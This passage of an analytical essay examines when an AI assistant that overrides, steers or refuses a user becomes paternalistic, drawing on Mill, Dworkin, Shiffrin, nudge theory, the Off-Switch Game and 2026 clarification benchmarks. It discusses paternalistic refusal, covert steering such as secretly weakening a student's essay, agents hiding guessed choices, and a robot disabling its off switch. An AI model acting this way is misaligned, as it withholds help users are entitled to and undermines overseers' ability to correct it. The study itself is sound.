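Approval of a disempowering conversation may also express what a person wants on reflection. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings could reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and they don't count deference in itself as disempowerment. Suppose one man has an assistant write all his messages to his landlord because he has better things to do, and another does the same because he no longer trusts his own judgment. Their logs could look alike, and both might give a thumbs-up. Only the second man has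 a problem, so a developer who treated both ratings as mistakes would be wrong about the first.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 228 people what kinds of support they would want when seeking advice, and these people considered emotional support and validation much less important from an AI than from someone close to them. But when another 500 people tried sycophantic, neutral and challenging versions of an AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, and were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. The experience may have led people away from what they really want from an AI, or the first group may not have known how pleasant such a conversation would be, which would make the second group's choice better informed. The second group spoke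 to each version for only three turns, though, so they knew how it felt to use but not what its advice would lead to.

Later ratings can also be flawed. Most of the users who adopted false beliefs with Claude's help kept believing them, so asking them again would have produced more approval. The same problem arises in the model of influenceable preferences, where a system judged by Bob's final preferences does best by changing them. RLHS avoids this problem in the shopping task only because the shopper's requirement doesn't change while the assistant talks to her.

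Hindsight also depends on what people get to see. In the shopping study, people who bought nothing learned nothing new before their second rating, so anyone the assistant had wrongly talked out of a suitable television would never have found out. Luck distorts later ratings too. If the committee doesn't ask the student about her essay, she may later rate the finished text as excellent help, while another student with the same text and a tougher interviewer regrets it. Simulating many possible interviews would average out the luck, but it would require predicting how this particular student would cope with each one.

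A developer has to choose when to ask the student for a rating, because her view may change. She may be relieved at midnight and embarrassed at the interview. Five years later, she may be glad of the scholarship or sorry that she never learned to write without help. She knows more after the interview than she did at midnight, which is a good reason to give her later rating more weight on whether the essay prepared her for questions. It is less clear that the later rating should decide how much her evening was worth, since by then she may have forgotten how tired she was.

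## When does acting for a person's good become paternalism?

Suppose a developer could predict that most students who submit essays written by their assistant will wish, five years later, that it had made them do the writing. The developer could train the assistant to provide outlines instead. The students might well benefit, but the decision about their essays is still theirs, and many people would call the policy paternalistic. The word plainly fits a law that makes motorcyclists wear helmets, but it is less obvious how it applies to an assistant, which can't fine or restrain anyone.

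### Interference and substituted judgment

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin says one person acts paternalistically toward another if three conditions hold: she interferes with his liberty or autonomy by acting or failing to act, he has not consented, and she does it only because she believes it will be good for him. Force, lying, imposing conditions and withholding information he has a right to are all clear cases of interference. Her behavior can be paternalistic even if he never objects, since he may not find out about it.

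Interference is the hardest of these to pin down. Dworkin imagines a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend in the child's interest. He acts for the child's good and without consent, but the child had no claim on the money, so it is hard to say what the father interfered with. An assistant that declines to write a student's essay is in a similar position, since it isn't clear that the student has a right to have it written.

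The philosopher Seana Shiffrin avoids this difficulty by defining paternalism in terms of judgment. Someone acts paternalistically, on this definition, when she substitutes her judgment for another person's in a matter that is his to decide, because she thinks hers is better. She doesn't have to force him to do anything. *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (Cholbi, 2016) defends a version of this view, on which even keeping quiet about something or making an offer can be paternalistic. For example, if a woman bribes a friend to do what she thinks is good for him, she gives him a reason to do it that is unrelated to why it is good.

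An assistant that refuses to write the student's essay because it trusts its own judgment about her evening over hers is paternalistic in Shiffrin's sense, even if it owes her nothing. The same refusal isn't paternalistic if the assistant refuses because the essay would deceive the committee. Both accounts therefore depend on motives, and people disagree about whether an assistant has any. We can instead look at why the developer trained it to refuse. Cholbi compares paternalism to cruelty, which we define by a cruel person's state of mind, although people can also be cruel without meaning to. A developer could likewise build a paternalistic assistant by accident, for instance by training it on judges' guesses about what is good for students.

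*Internal and External Paternalism* defines paternalism more broadly, to include interfering with how a person makes a decision, even when the one interfering is merely indifferent to her values. An assistant that never tried to find out what the student cares about could count as indifferent without opposing anything she wants.

### Mill's argument and its limits

John Stuart Mill gave the classic argument against paternalism in *On Liberty* (1859). Under his Harm Principle, an adult's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him. Other people may reason with him, plead with him and press unwanted advice on him, but they may not force him or make him suffer for ignoring it.

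Mill's main reasons against interference concern knowledge. Even the most ordinary person knows her own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else can, while outsiders rely on general presumptions, which may be false or may not fit her. He thought the strongest argument was that when the public interferes in private matters, it probably interferes wrongly, because it mistakes its own tastes for what is good for everyone.

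Mill had in mind officials and neighbors who see a person only from the outside. An assistant that has read the student's messages for a year, and knows how scholarship interviews usually go, may predict some results of her choice better than she can. Mill says he gives up any appeal to abstract right and rests his case on utility, so this part of his case weakens if someone can reliably improve people's lives against their will. Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* that governments could often do this. She thinks people reason so badly that their choices undercut their own goals, and that preventing some of those choices would serve their goals better.

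Mill also thought a person's own way of laying out his life is best because it is his own, whatever its other merits. This argument doesn't depend on who predicts better. If it is right, the student loses something whenever an assistant decides for her, even when it decides well. Mill believed that only free choice produces independent and original characters, but Berlin objected in *Two Concepts of Liberty* that fiery individualists have come at least as often from strict communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland, as from tolerant ones.

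Mill did allow a bystander to seize a person who is about to step onto an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the person doesn't want to fall into the river. But if a fall is possible rather than certain, the bystander should warn the person and let him decide, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to think clearly.

The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished soft from hard paternalism. In this case, a *soft* paternalist would stop the man to find out whether he knows about the bridge and is choosing freely. If so, the soft paternalist would let him cross, even to his death. A *hard* paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway. On the soft view, as Arneson (1998) describes it in *Paternalism*, paternalism can be justified only when the person's choice was not substantially voluntary.

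The student who hasn't heard about the interview is like the man at the bridge, except that her assistant always has time to tell her, so soft paternalism would seldom let it do more than tell her. It is harder to say whether exhaustion makes her choice less than voluntary. Mill's exceptions are much more extreme, and if tiredness were enough, an assistant could overrule most of what people ask for late at night. A user in the middle of a manic episode is closer to what he meant.

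Dworkin also distinguishes *weak* paternalists, who interfere only with means that are likely to defeat a person's own ends, from *strong* paternalists, who also interfere with ends they consider mistaken. Suppose a man is about to jump out of a window. If he believes he will float to the ground, a weak paternalist may restrain him. If he is jumping because he thinks it important to be spontaneous, only a strong paternalist may restrain him.

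An assistant that replaces the student's finished text is correcting her means if it does so because the text would probably lose her the scholarship, and her ends if it does so because she ought to care more about writing. In practice the two are hard to tell apart, because she wants to win, to become a writer and to get some sleep. An assistant that claims to be fixing only her means has chosen which of these ends they should serve. It also has to decide how likely failure must be before it steps in. Mill thought that when harm is possible but not certain, only the person taking the risk can judge whether it is worth taking.

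### From informing to covert steering

An assistant can influence the student in many ways without forcing her. In each case in the table, the assistant acts for her own good and without her agreement.

| What the assistant does | In the student's case | Paternalism by Dworkin's conditions? | By Shiffrin's account? |
|---|---|---|---|
| informs | mentions the interview, then writes the essay | no | no |
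| warns | adds that finished text may be hard to defend there | no | no |
| advises | recommends the outline, gives reasons and leaves the choice to her | no | no, unless it pressures her |
| slows her down | makes her answer questions about her ideas before it writes anything | yes, mildly | yes, unless it is only checking that she knows the facts |
| dilutes the work | secretly writes a weak essay so that she will have to revise it | yes | yes |
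| refuses | openly declines because writing would be good for her | doubtful | yes |
| steers covertly | hides the fact that it can write finished text | yes | yes |

Mill considers a warning label on a bottle of poison harmless, since the buyer can't wish not to know what is in it. Cholbi adds that offering someone reasons shows at least some confidence in her ability to weigh them. But the philosopher George Tsai points out that people can also give reasons disrespectfully, for instance by overwhelming someone with them while hurrying her to decide. An assistant can produce twenty well-written reasons in a few seconds and repeat them every time she asks for an essay.

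Delaying help can be more intrusive than it seems. Mill objected to taxing alcohol merely to make it harder to get, because every price increase is a prohibition for those who can't afford it. Similarly, ten minutes of questions would be a minor inconvenience to the student on a free afternoon, but ten minutes before a midnight deadline they amount to a refusal to help.

If an AI assistant openly refuses to write a student's essay, she is at least free to write it herself or ask someone else. If it secretly weakens the essay, she may submit it. Dworkin discusses doctors who prescribe placebos. The patient may be better off, but has reasoned from a false belief. Secretly weakened work also leaves the student reasoning from a false belief, often without making her better off.

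Mill would let a person refuse company or favors to someone whose conduct he dislikes, because this is a use of his own freedom. A tutor who hates ghostwriting can turn the student down on that ground. An assistant that declines probably isn't exercising that kind of freedom, though the company behind it may have some say over what it sells. The company's refusal isn't paternalistic if it simply doesn't want to sell essays, but Shiffrin's account applies to the company if it withholds them for the student's benefit.

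Covert steering also comes in degrees. Cholbi imagines a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her adult son from drinking and deceives him in one of three ways.

- She hides a friend's invitation to the pub, after he has already decided not to drink.
- She exaggerates the dangers of alcohol so that he will decide against it.
- She spends years keeping all mention of alcohol from him, so that drinking never occurs to him as an option.

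All three are deceptions, so the differences between them should show what paternalism adds. Cholbi thinks the hidden invitation is the least objectionable because it serves a plan the son made himself. The exaggeration interferes with how he makes his plans, and the censorship limits what he can consider. By the same reasoning, hiding a "write it for me" button from a student who has resolved to write her own essay is less serious than exaggerating the dangers of the interview, and both are less serious than keeping her from ever thinking of asking for finished text.

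How deep a level an assistant consults therefore doesn't determine how far it overrides a person. It can estimate what she would want if she were better informed, and use the estimate only to choose the fact she most needs to hear. This isn't paternalistic on either account, but acting on the estimate instead of her answer is.

### Berlin on the "real self"

Isaiah Berlin accepted that one person may know what is good for another, and that coercing someone may occasionally benefit him. He objected to saying that the person has really *chosen* what is good for him, through a rational self that he may know nothing about. Berlin called this a "monstrous impersonation". It treats what someone would choose if he were different as what he actually chooses. A ruler who accepts this reasoning can bully and torture people in the name of their real selves and claim that they are free.

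An assistant can take the same step Berlin described in states, though an unwanted outline is a much smaller matter. If it tells the student "I've written what you really wanted," it conceals a disagreement that "I think an outline would be better for you" would have made clear. That claim also makes Dworkin's consent condition useless, because if her real self wanted the outline, she has consented to it, and by the same reasoning no act for her good could be paternalistic.

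Railton's ideal adviser, Lonnie-Plus, doesn't have to replace Lonnie's decision, since his advice concerns what is good for Lonnie. Stopping the woman who reaches for bleach in Yudkowsky's example also carries little risk of paternalism, because she wants water now and would put the glass down if someone told her what was in it. An assistant can often apply the same test, for example by telling the student about the interview and seeing whether she still wants the essay. If she does, her ignorance of the interview no longer explains her request. To maintain that she really wants something else, the assistant has to suppose some deeper flaw in her, and the more flaws it supposes, the less the "real" preference has to do with her.

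Systems like DAWN infer people's motivations from records of what they do. An inferred value may be accurate and useful, but the person never asserted it and may not recognize it, so it is hard for her to argue with an assistant that cites it against her.

### Nudges and purified preferences

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed a gentler way to help people choose well. A *nudge* is a way of arranging a choice that predictably changes people's behavior without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. A cafeteria manager might put fruit at eye level, or an employer might enroll staff in a pension plan that they can easily leave. Thaler and Sunstein call their view *libertarian paternalism* and say it aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves".

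They also argue that influence is unavoidable. Wherever the manager puts the food, its position will affect what people take, so the manager may as well choose an arrangement that helps them. An assistant has the same problem when the student types "help with my essay", because it must begin with something and many users will accept whatever comes first.

Most nudges don't meet Dworkin's conditions for paternalism, because they don't interfere with anyone's liberty. He remarks that "benevolence" would describe them as well. He worries about the nudges people don't notice. In one experiment, office workers paid for their coffee more often when a picture of eyes hung above the machine, although most had not noticed the picture or had not connected it with paying. Under one test Dworkin considers for such cases, a nudge limits someone's autonomy if she would reject its influence once she knew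 about it, and it would then stop working on her.

Disclosure doesn't always have that effect. In a study of end-of-life care by George Loewenstein and colleagues, a default option influenced people just as much after they learned that someone had set it because people usually stick with defaults. So being open about a nudge takes away little of its influence. But an assistant could therefore explain exactly why it lists the outline first and still get most students to choose it.

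A deeper problem is that it is unclear what "as judged by themselves" refers to. Thaler and Sunstein say that the cafeteria's customers are swayed by the arrangement because they lack well-formed preferences, so the manager can't simply find out what they prefer. Thaler and Sunstein instead appeal to what people would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden criticize this idea of an inner agent and add that economists make no attempt to describe its psychology.

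In one of their examples, students who had just received a coffee mug would give it up for a median price of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the gap looks irrational. But the results don't show whether the first price is too high or the second too low, and it isn't clear that a perfectly attentive student would settle on either. In another experiment, workers choosing a snack for the following week picked unhealthy ones more often in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier, than just after lunch. A planner who calls the afternoon choice a mistake may only be expressing their own preference for healthy snacks.

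Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear. A household that pays more than it needs to for the same electricity is mistaken by its own standards, because nobody wants to pay extra. The student's case is less clear, like the snack example. If she asks for coaching on Sunday afternoons and for finished text at night, an assistant might treat the Sunday choice as her real preference and the night choice as distorted by the late hour. It could equally treat the Sunday choice as the distorted one, because on Sundays she forgets how tired she gets.

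*The Econ within or the Econ above* argues that this method, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman calls *preference purification*, can rest on structural rationality (roughly, whether a person's attitudes fit together) and doesn't need an inner agent who reasons perfectly. An assistant could then justifiably point out that taking finished text every night fits poorly with wanting to become a writer, but that alone doesn't show which of the two she should give up. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, economists' approaches differ mainly in which principle they use to infer true preferences from behavior. Some require that true preferences don't vary with context, and others require consumer sovereignty. The snack experiment shows why it can be hard to satisfy both principles.

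Hausman supports purifying preferences to measure how well people are doing, but has serious reservations about using nudges to change what they do. Infante and colleagues acknowledge in their reply to him, *'On the Econ within'* (2016), that he doesn't fully endorse the approach they attack. A developer could similarly use inferred values to evaluate an assistant after the fact, without letting the assistant act on them against a user's stated wishes.

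### The 2026 case for training on wellbeing

Some researchers think assistants are too compliant because developers train them to win immediate approval. *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Repeated over several weeks, it can keep the user from facing the truth, and rating each answer separately would not reveal this.

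One proposal is for each provider to offer at least one widely accessible mode that it trains and tests for long-term wellbeing, and to keep the usual training for tasks like coding and summarizing. Users would opt in and pick a role for the assistant: a concierge who does what they ask, a collaborator who thinks with them, or a coach who challenges them. When the assistant pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's own goals or the evidence. The user could overrule it, change the goal or switch roles. In more serious cases, the assistant would move from nudging to challenging the user, and then to suggesting outside help.

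Training such a mode requires a measure of success. An easy method is to score each answer for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty. Developers could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The most demanding option is to follow up with people days or weeks later and favor the kinds of conversation they regret least.

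Laukkonen and colleagues argue more broadly that an AI system can avoid every harm on a safety checklist and still do nothing to improve anyone's life, and that developers who deal with failures one at a time sometimes act only after the damage is done. They suggest that a system aimed at flourishing might avoid faults such as sycophancy without separate fixes. They draw on a comparison with psychology, where methods for building people's strengths have also reduced psychiatric symptoms. The comparison makes the idea worth testing, but it isn't evidence about how AI models respond to training.

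They recognize the danger of paternalism and distinguish "consented guidance" from "technocratic imposition". Guidance is consented when people choose to let a system help them live up to their own deeper goals. It becomes technocratic imposition when someone else sets or enforces those goals. Cholbi's account supports the distinction, because agreeing to guidance is itself a use of the person's own judgment. For example, a student who chooses a coach has little ground for complaint when it gives her an outline.

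Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and the design of the interface can still steer people. For example, "coach" may sound more admirable than "concierge". It is also unclear how much a user agrees to. They suggest measures that include a life satisfaction scale and a questionnaire that also covers relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Assistants trained on different measures could give the student different advice about her evening, and few users would know which assistant they had chosen.

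People who most need a challenge may be the least likely to ask for one. Someone whose assistant keeps confirming a delusion has no obvious reason to switch it to coaching. Anderson and colleagues want wellbeing modes to check for warning signs, such as lost sleep or growing certainty on weak evidence, and to slow the conversation down. But this protects only people who have opted in. Extending the protection to everyone would help more people but need a justification other than consent. Soft paternalism could justify it when a user can no longer choose freely, but not when she just prefers agreeable answers.

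Their comparison with people we trust is uneven for the same reason. They mention a therapist, a mentor and a parent who doesn't give in to every request for candy. Adults choose their therapists and mentors and can leave them, but a child can't leave a parent, and Mill excluded children from his principle.

Neither group of researchers has tested a wellbeing mode. Anderson and colleagues cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues, which found that people readily follow personal advice from AI but that their wellbeing doesn't improve. Anderson and colleagues take this as a sign that current assistants serve people badly. It could also mean that an assistant's advice does little for wellbeing however the assistant is trained. In that case, a coach would take away some of users' freedom without benefiting them much.

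People may also resist paternalism. Psychologists since Jack Brehm in the 1960s have used the term *reactance* for the urge to push back when one's freedom seems threatened. Mill described something similar when he wrote that the Puritans' strict morals produced a fashion for coarseness under Charles II. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when an assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. These complaints show little about typical users, since they come only from people annoyed enough to write. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people rated critical replies lower, but they had asked the assistant about a dispute. They might react differently to a refusal or to unrequested advice, such as a remark about sleep in reply to a question about punctuation.

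People's objections may also depend more on the goal than on the method. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people on the left usually supported a type of nudge when the example served a liberal cause and opposed it when the example served a conservative one, and people on the right did the reverse. So a developer that asked users whether its assistant was manipulative might mostly learn whether they agreed with the assistant's goals.

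### Binding oneself in advance

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Some psychiatric patients similarly agree, while well, that doctors may force treatment on them during an episode. Cholbi holds that this force isn't paternalistic, because the patient consented to it.

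The student did something similar last month when she told her assistant to withhold finished text. If that consent still counts, the assistant can refuse her tonight without being paternalistic. But the patient planned for a time when he would be unable to decide, whereas the student, though tired, understands what she is asking for.

Mill's view supports following tonight's request. He argued that nobody can sell himself into slavery, because freedom doesn't include the freedom to give it up for good. He thought this reasoning applied far more widely, and that people should perhaps have some liberty to withdraw from any agreement that isn't about money. He did think that promises create moral obligations when others have built their plans on them, but nobody has built plans on what the student told her assistant, so that reason for holding her to it doesn't apply.

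On the other hand, she gave the instruction to help her resist temptation, and it cannot do that if it lapses as soon as she wants it to. An assistant that always follows her latest request takes away a useful means of self-control, and also fails to respect her decisions.

She can avoid much of the conflict by setting the terms herself. She might tell the assistant to withhold finished text until June, except for anything due the same day, and to provide it anyway if she still wants it ten minutes after asking. In Thaler and Sunstein's favorite savings plan, employees similarly commit part of their future raises to a pension before they have the money, and can leave the plan if they change their minds. Mill cites Wilhelm von Humboldt's view that agreements about personal services should bind people only for a limited time. An expiry date on her instructions would keep the assistant from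 following ones she has outgrown. The ten-minute wait would be mildly paternalistic if the assistant imposed it, but here it is part of her own plan.

An assistant could suggest such terms when she first gives the instruction. This would take her a minute, and the assistant would not have to guess later which of her conflicting wishes to follow.

### One view of the good for a billion people

A teacher who believes everyone should write their own essays influences a few hundred students. According to Laukkonen and colleagues, more than a billion people use standalone AI systems each month, and Google's AI search summaries reach more than two billion. If one company trained its assistant to slightly favor ambition over rest, the assistant could move a great many people in the same direction. Each of them might have consented and might find the individual nudges too small to resent.

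Mill worried about something similar in schools. He wanted the state to ensure that children were educated but not to provide most of the education itself, because a general state education was "a mere contrivance for moulding people to be exactly like one another". He would accept state schools only as one among many competing experiments. People can switch assistants more easily than children can change schools, so the danger is smaller, but it would grow if the leading assistants all held much the same view of a good life. Laukkonen and colleagues want communities to be able to adapt AI systems to their own values, and want oversight to be spread across many centers. Several of these researchers work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, companies that would have to give up some control for this to happen.

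Mistakes also do more harm at scale. A friend who wrongly thinks that the student needs a push harms one person, but a developer who wrongly believes that students in general do better with outlines repeats the mistake with every student who doesn't. Mill had the same worry about general presumptions. An assistant can adjust to the person better than a law can, but only as far as it understands her.

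The company's interests matter too. Mill thought people should be free to advise one another about their own affairs, but he was unsure whether this freedom should extend to those who profit from what they recommend, such as the owners of gambling houses. Anderson and colleagues point out that pricing by usage rewards continued conversation even when less of it would be better. A company that charges this way might come to define wellbeing to include spending a lot of time with its assistant.

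An assistant that follows every request to the letter still influences its users, so the company behind it isn't neutral. If the assistant writes finished text for every student who asks, fewer of them may learn to write, even though nobody decided that this was good for them. The company can make the alternatives easy to find and leave, so that a student who wants coaching and one who wants a finished essay by midnight can both get what they asked for.

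## When should an assistant comply, ask or act on its own guess?

Even if coaching and finished essays are equally easy to find, an assistant will sometimes think that a student has picked the wrong one. It can then comply, ask her a question or do what it thinks is better. One way to choose is to treat this as a decision under uncertainty and estimate how likely the student and the assistant each are to be right, and how bad a mistake would be.

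### Who is probably right?

Suppose that one of two options, the finished essay or the outline, is better for the student. She picks the better one with probability p and the assistant does so with probability q. Their errors are independent, meaning that a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely. They disagree only when exactly one of them is right. The assistant alone is right with probability q(1 − p), and she alone is right with probability p(1 − q). So when they disagree, the probability that the assistant is right is

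q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the chance that the assistant is right when it disagrees with her is 0.08/0.26, or 0.31. An assistant that is right four times out of five overall would be wrong in more than two thirds of its disagreements with her. With p = 0.7 and q = 0.9, the chance is 0.27/0.34, or 0.79. It is above one half whenever q is larger than p.

An assistant rarely knows p or q. To estimate p, it needs a standard for what is good for her, and philosophers disagree about which standard is right. To estimate q, it would have to find out how its past advice turned out, and few students come back to tell it.

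### What a mistake would cost

The assistant can be probably right and still do better to comply. Let r be the probability that it is right when they disagree. If it complies and the outline was better, she loses A. If it sends the outline and the essay was better, she loses B. Overriding her also costs her v, the worth of deciding for herself, whoever turns out to be right. A question costs c in time and annoyance. Her expected losses are then:

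- comply: r × A
- act on the guess: (1 − r) × B + v
- ask: c, if her answer settles the matter

The table uses r = 0.79 and invented costs.

| Disagreement | A | B | v | c | Comply | Act on the guess | Ask | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| essay or outline, with the deadline at midnight | 2 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 1.0 | ask |
| her date format, which the committee's form rejects | 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.6 | 0.1 | 1.0 | act and tell her |
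| a comma she likes and the assistant doesn't | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | comply |

In the first row, giving her an outline by mistake could make her miss the deadline, while writing the essay by mistake would only mean an awkward interview. If she has gone to bed and can't answer, the assistant should write the essay, even though its guess that the outline would be better is probably right. In the second row, B is small because she can change the date back in seconds. She can do that only if she notices the change, so the assistant has to tell her about it.

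A question settles the matter only if it gives the assistant or the person new information. Asking "Are you sure?" may just get the same answer. Telling her that the committee may interview her about the essay, then asking if she still wants the assistant to write it, gives her a fact that could change her mind.

The weakest part of the calculation is v, because there is no agreed way to measure it. Giving it a number also implies that a large enough benefit could outweigh her say. Anyone who thinks the decision about the essay is hers will reject that on the moral grounds in the previous section, and will use r only to judge whether the assistant should speak up.

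### When their errors are related

The student and her assistant may both have read the same outdated web page, which wrongly says that the committee doesn't hold interviews. Let k be the increase in the probability that both are wrong, compared with the case where their errors are independent. The probability of each of the two ways to disagree then falls by k. With p = 0.7, q = 0.9 and k = 0.05, they disagree in 24% of cases instead of 34%, and the assistant is right in 92% of those disagreements instead of 79%. But when they agree, the probability that they are right falls from 0.95 to 0.89. If the assistant just copies her opinion, it never disagrees with her, and she learns nothing from its agreement.

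The probability that only the assistant is right exceeds the probability that only she is right by q − p, however large k is. Related errors therefore change how confident the assistant should be when it disagrees with her, but not which of the two is more likely to be right on average.

Averages can still mislead. Suppose half of their decisions depend on facts about scholarships and half on her own tastes. On the facts, she is right 45% of the time and the assistant 99%. On her tastes, she is right 95% of the time and the assistant 81%. Their averages are still 70% and 90%. But when they disagree, the assistant is right 99% of the time about facts and only 18% of the time about her tastes. An assistant that applied its average success rate to every disagreement would overrule her about her own tastes, even though it is usually wrong when they disagree about them.

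### Why uncertainty favors deferring

Researchers have studied similar choices with *assistance games*, mathematical models in which a person and a machine both try to get what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is, so the machine has to learn it from what she does. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses such a model to examine when a robot would let a person switch it off.

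The robot is considering an action but doesn't know U, the action's value to the person. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. A rational person allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting prevents harmful actions.

Suppose an assistant wants to rewrite the opening of the student's essay, and the change is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Making the change without asking is worth 2 on average. Proposing it first is worth 6, because she accepts it if it is good and refuses it if it is bad. Even if the assistant is 99% sure the change is good, proposing it is worth 9.9 and making it without asking is worth 9.8. If the person never errs, the assistant therefore never gains by bypassing her, though it gains less from asking as it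 becomes more certain.

The result changes once she makes mistakes. Suppose she judges the proposal correctly 90% of the time. At 60% confidence, proposing is worth 5 and is still better than acting. At 99% confidence, it is worth only 8.9, so the robot does better to act without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger a big red off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, they show that the advantage of waiting is

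Δ = σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here π(U) is the probability that she lets the action go ahead, and E[π′(U)] is how strongly, on average, her decision responds to the action's real value. Pr(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. Waiting is worthwhile when the robot is uncertain and her decisions reflect what is good for her, but not when the robot is confident and she overrules it more or less at random.

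A designer can't fix this by making the robot as unsure as possible. In simulations, a robot that was more uncertain than its evidence justified deferred more but achieved less for its user, and the loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from.

The model also assumes that waiting has no downside, which isn't true at midnight, and that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. An assistant that can read a year of someone's messages has another source. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, gather the information and then decide for itself.

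### Obeying when the model of the person is incomplete

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, a person gives orders and a robot can disobey when it estimates that another action would serve her better. Milli and colleagues found that the robot eventually gains more from disobeying an erratic person than a careful one. But an erratic person's orders are also poorer evidence of what she wants, so the robot takes longer to gain anything and can do worse with her early on than with a more careful person.

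A robot can do worse than if it simply obeyed when its model leaves out something the person cares about. If its model includes extra features the person doesn't care about, the robot obeys more than it needs to, but in the simulations it still learned to do as well as possible. Designers should therefore include too many possible concerns rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also suggest a way for a robot to detect that its model is incomplete. The robot follows the person's first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences that best explain that order would have led it to do the same thing. If they often would not have, the person is probably acting on something the model leaves out, and the robot should keep obeying. In simulations, this check helped when the model was missing features and did no harm when it wasn't.

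Suppose the student keeps cutting the story about her grandmother, although it is the best part of the essay. If her assistant's model includes only grades, deadlines and style, it can't explain her edits. The assistant should infer that it has probably missed something, such as her wish to keep her family private, not that she is bad at editing. Unlike Milli and colleagues' robot, it can ask her.

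### Which questions are worth asking

Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question as

V = E[value of the best result after the answer] − E[value of the best result now]

Suppose the assistant must choose whether to open the essay with her grandmother's illness or her summer job. Opening with the illness is worth 10 if she is happy for strangers to read about it and −20 if she isn't, and the assistant thinks there is a 70% chance that she is. Opening with the job is worth 5 either way. Without asking, the assistant should choose the job, because the illness is worth only 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If it asks, it can use the illness when she is happy to share it and the job when she isn't, which is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 5 = 8.5 on average. Asking therefore adds 3.5, so the assistant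 should ask if the burden of the interruption is less than that. Asking adds nothing if the assistant would write the same essay whatever she answered.

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from underspecified ones. "Make this better" is ambiguous because it isn't clear what the person wants. "Write my scholarship essay" is clear but underspecified if the assistant knows nothing about the person's life. Missing information is harder to detect than ambiguity because nothing in the wording reveals it.

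### How often models ask

Models often notice an ambiguity and carry on regardless. In *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026), the Claude models asked for clarification most often, but in at most about 5% of their answers to ambiguous questions. *Ambig-DS* (2026) gave data-science agents tasks that didn't make clear what to predict, without inviting them to ask. Agents built on leading models of the time chose the wrong target without mentioning the problem in 39% to 63% of runs. Even when they had acknowledged the ambiguity in their working, they almost never flagged the choice in their final answers so that a user could change it.

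Some agents ask when they have a tool for it. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), which used office tasks with missing details, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked their first question about halfway through, when they had already based much of the work on a guess.

Success rates can hide this guessing. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 runs in which an agent ended up with the item the user meant. In 69 of them, at least two items still fitted the request when the agent chose. The agent had received a clarifying answer beforehand in only three runs, so these successes were largely due to luck.

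Making agents ask more questions doesn't solve the problem. On the ambiguous financial questions in *FinInteract* (2026), GPT-5 scored 0.6% without asking anything, 20.2% when it could ask the user yes-or-no questions, and 1.5% when it had to ask more of them. It scored 95.4% once the ambiguity was resolved for it, so it was able to answer but failed to ask the questions that would have revealed what the user meant.

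In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users with different backgrounds restate 74 web tasks in their own words. Across nine models, average task completion fell from 0.689 with the original instructions to 0.441 with the restated ones. The agents asked 609 questions in 3,330 runs, and only 24% of them were about something the user had left out. When the researchers required GPT-6 Astra to ask at least one question before acting, its completion of the users' requests went from 0.434 to 0.421. Showing it the user's profile didn't help overall either.

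In 59.9% of the *PersonaCUABench* cases where a reworded request lowered the score, the agent tried to do what the user asked but got something wrong. Another 11.2% weren't really failures, because the scoring penalized the agent for stopping for a review the user had requested. The users in these tests were language models, so the exact rates may differ with real people. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise concludes, from tests on two small models, that using the user's answer well matters at least as much as deciding to ask.

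### Training models to ask

Ordinary RLHF discourages questions because judges score one answer at a time, and a question doesn't yet give the user what she asked for. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead scores an answer by how well the conversation is likely to go after it. A language model plays the user in several simulated continuations, each a few turns long. The reward is their average quality, which combines success at the task with an AI judge's rating of the interaction, minus a penalty for length.

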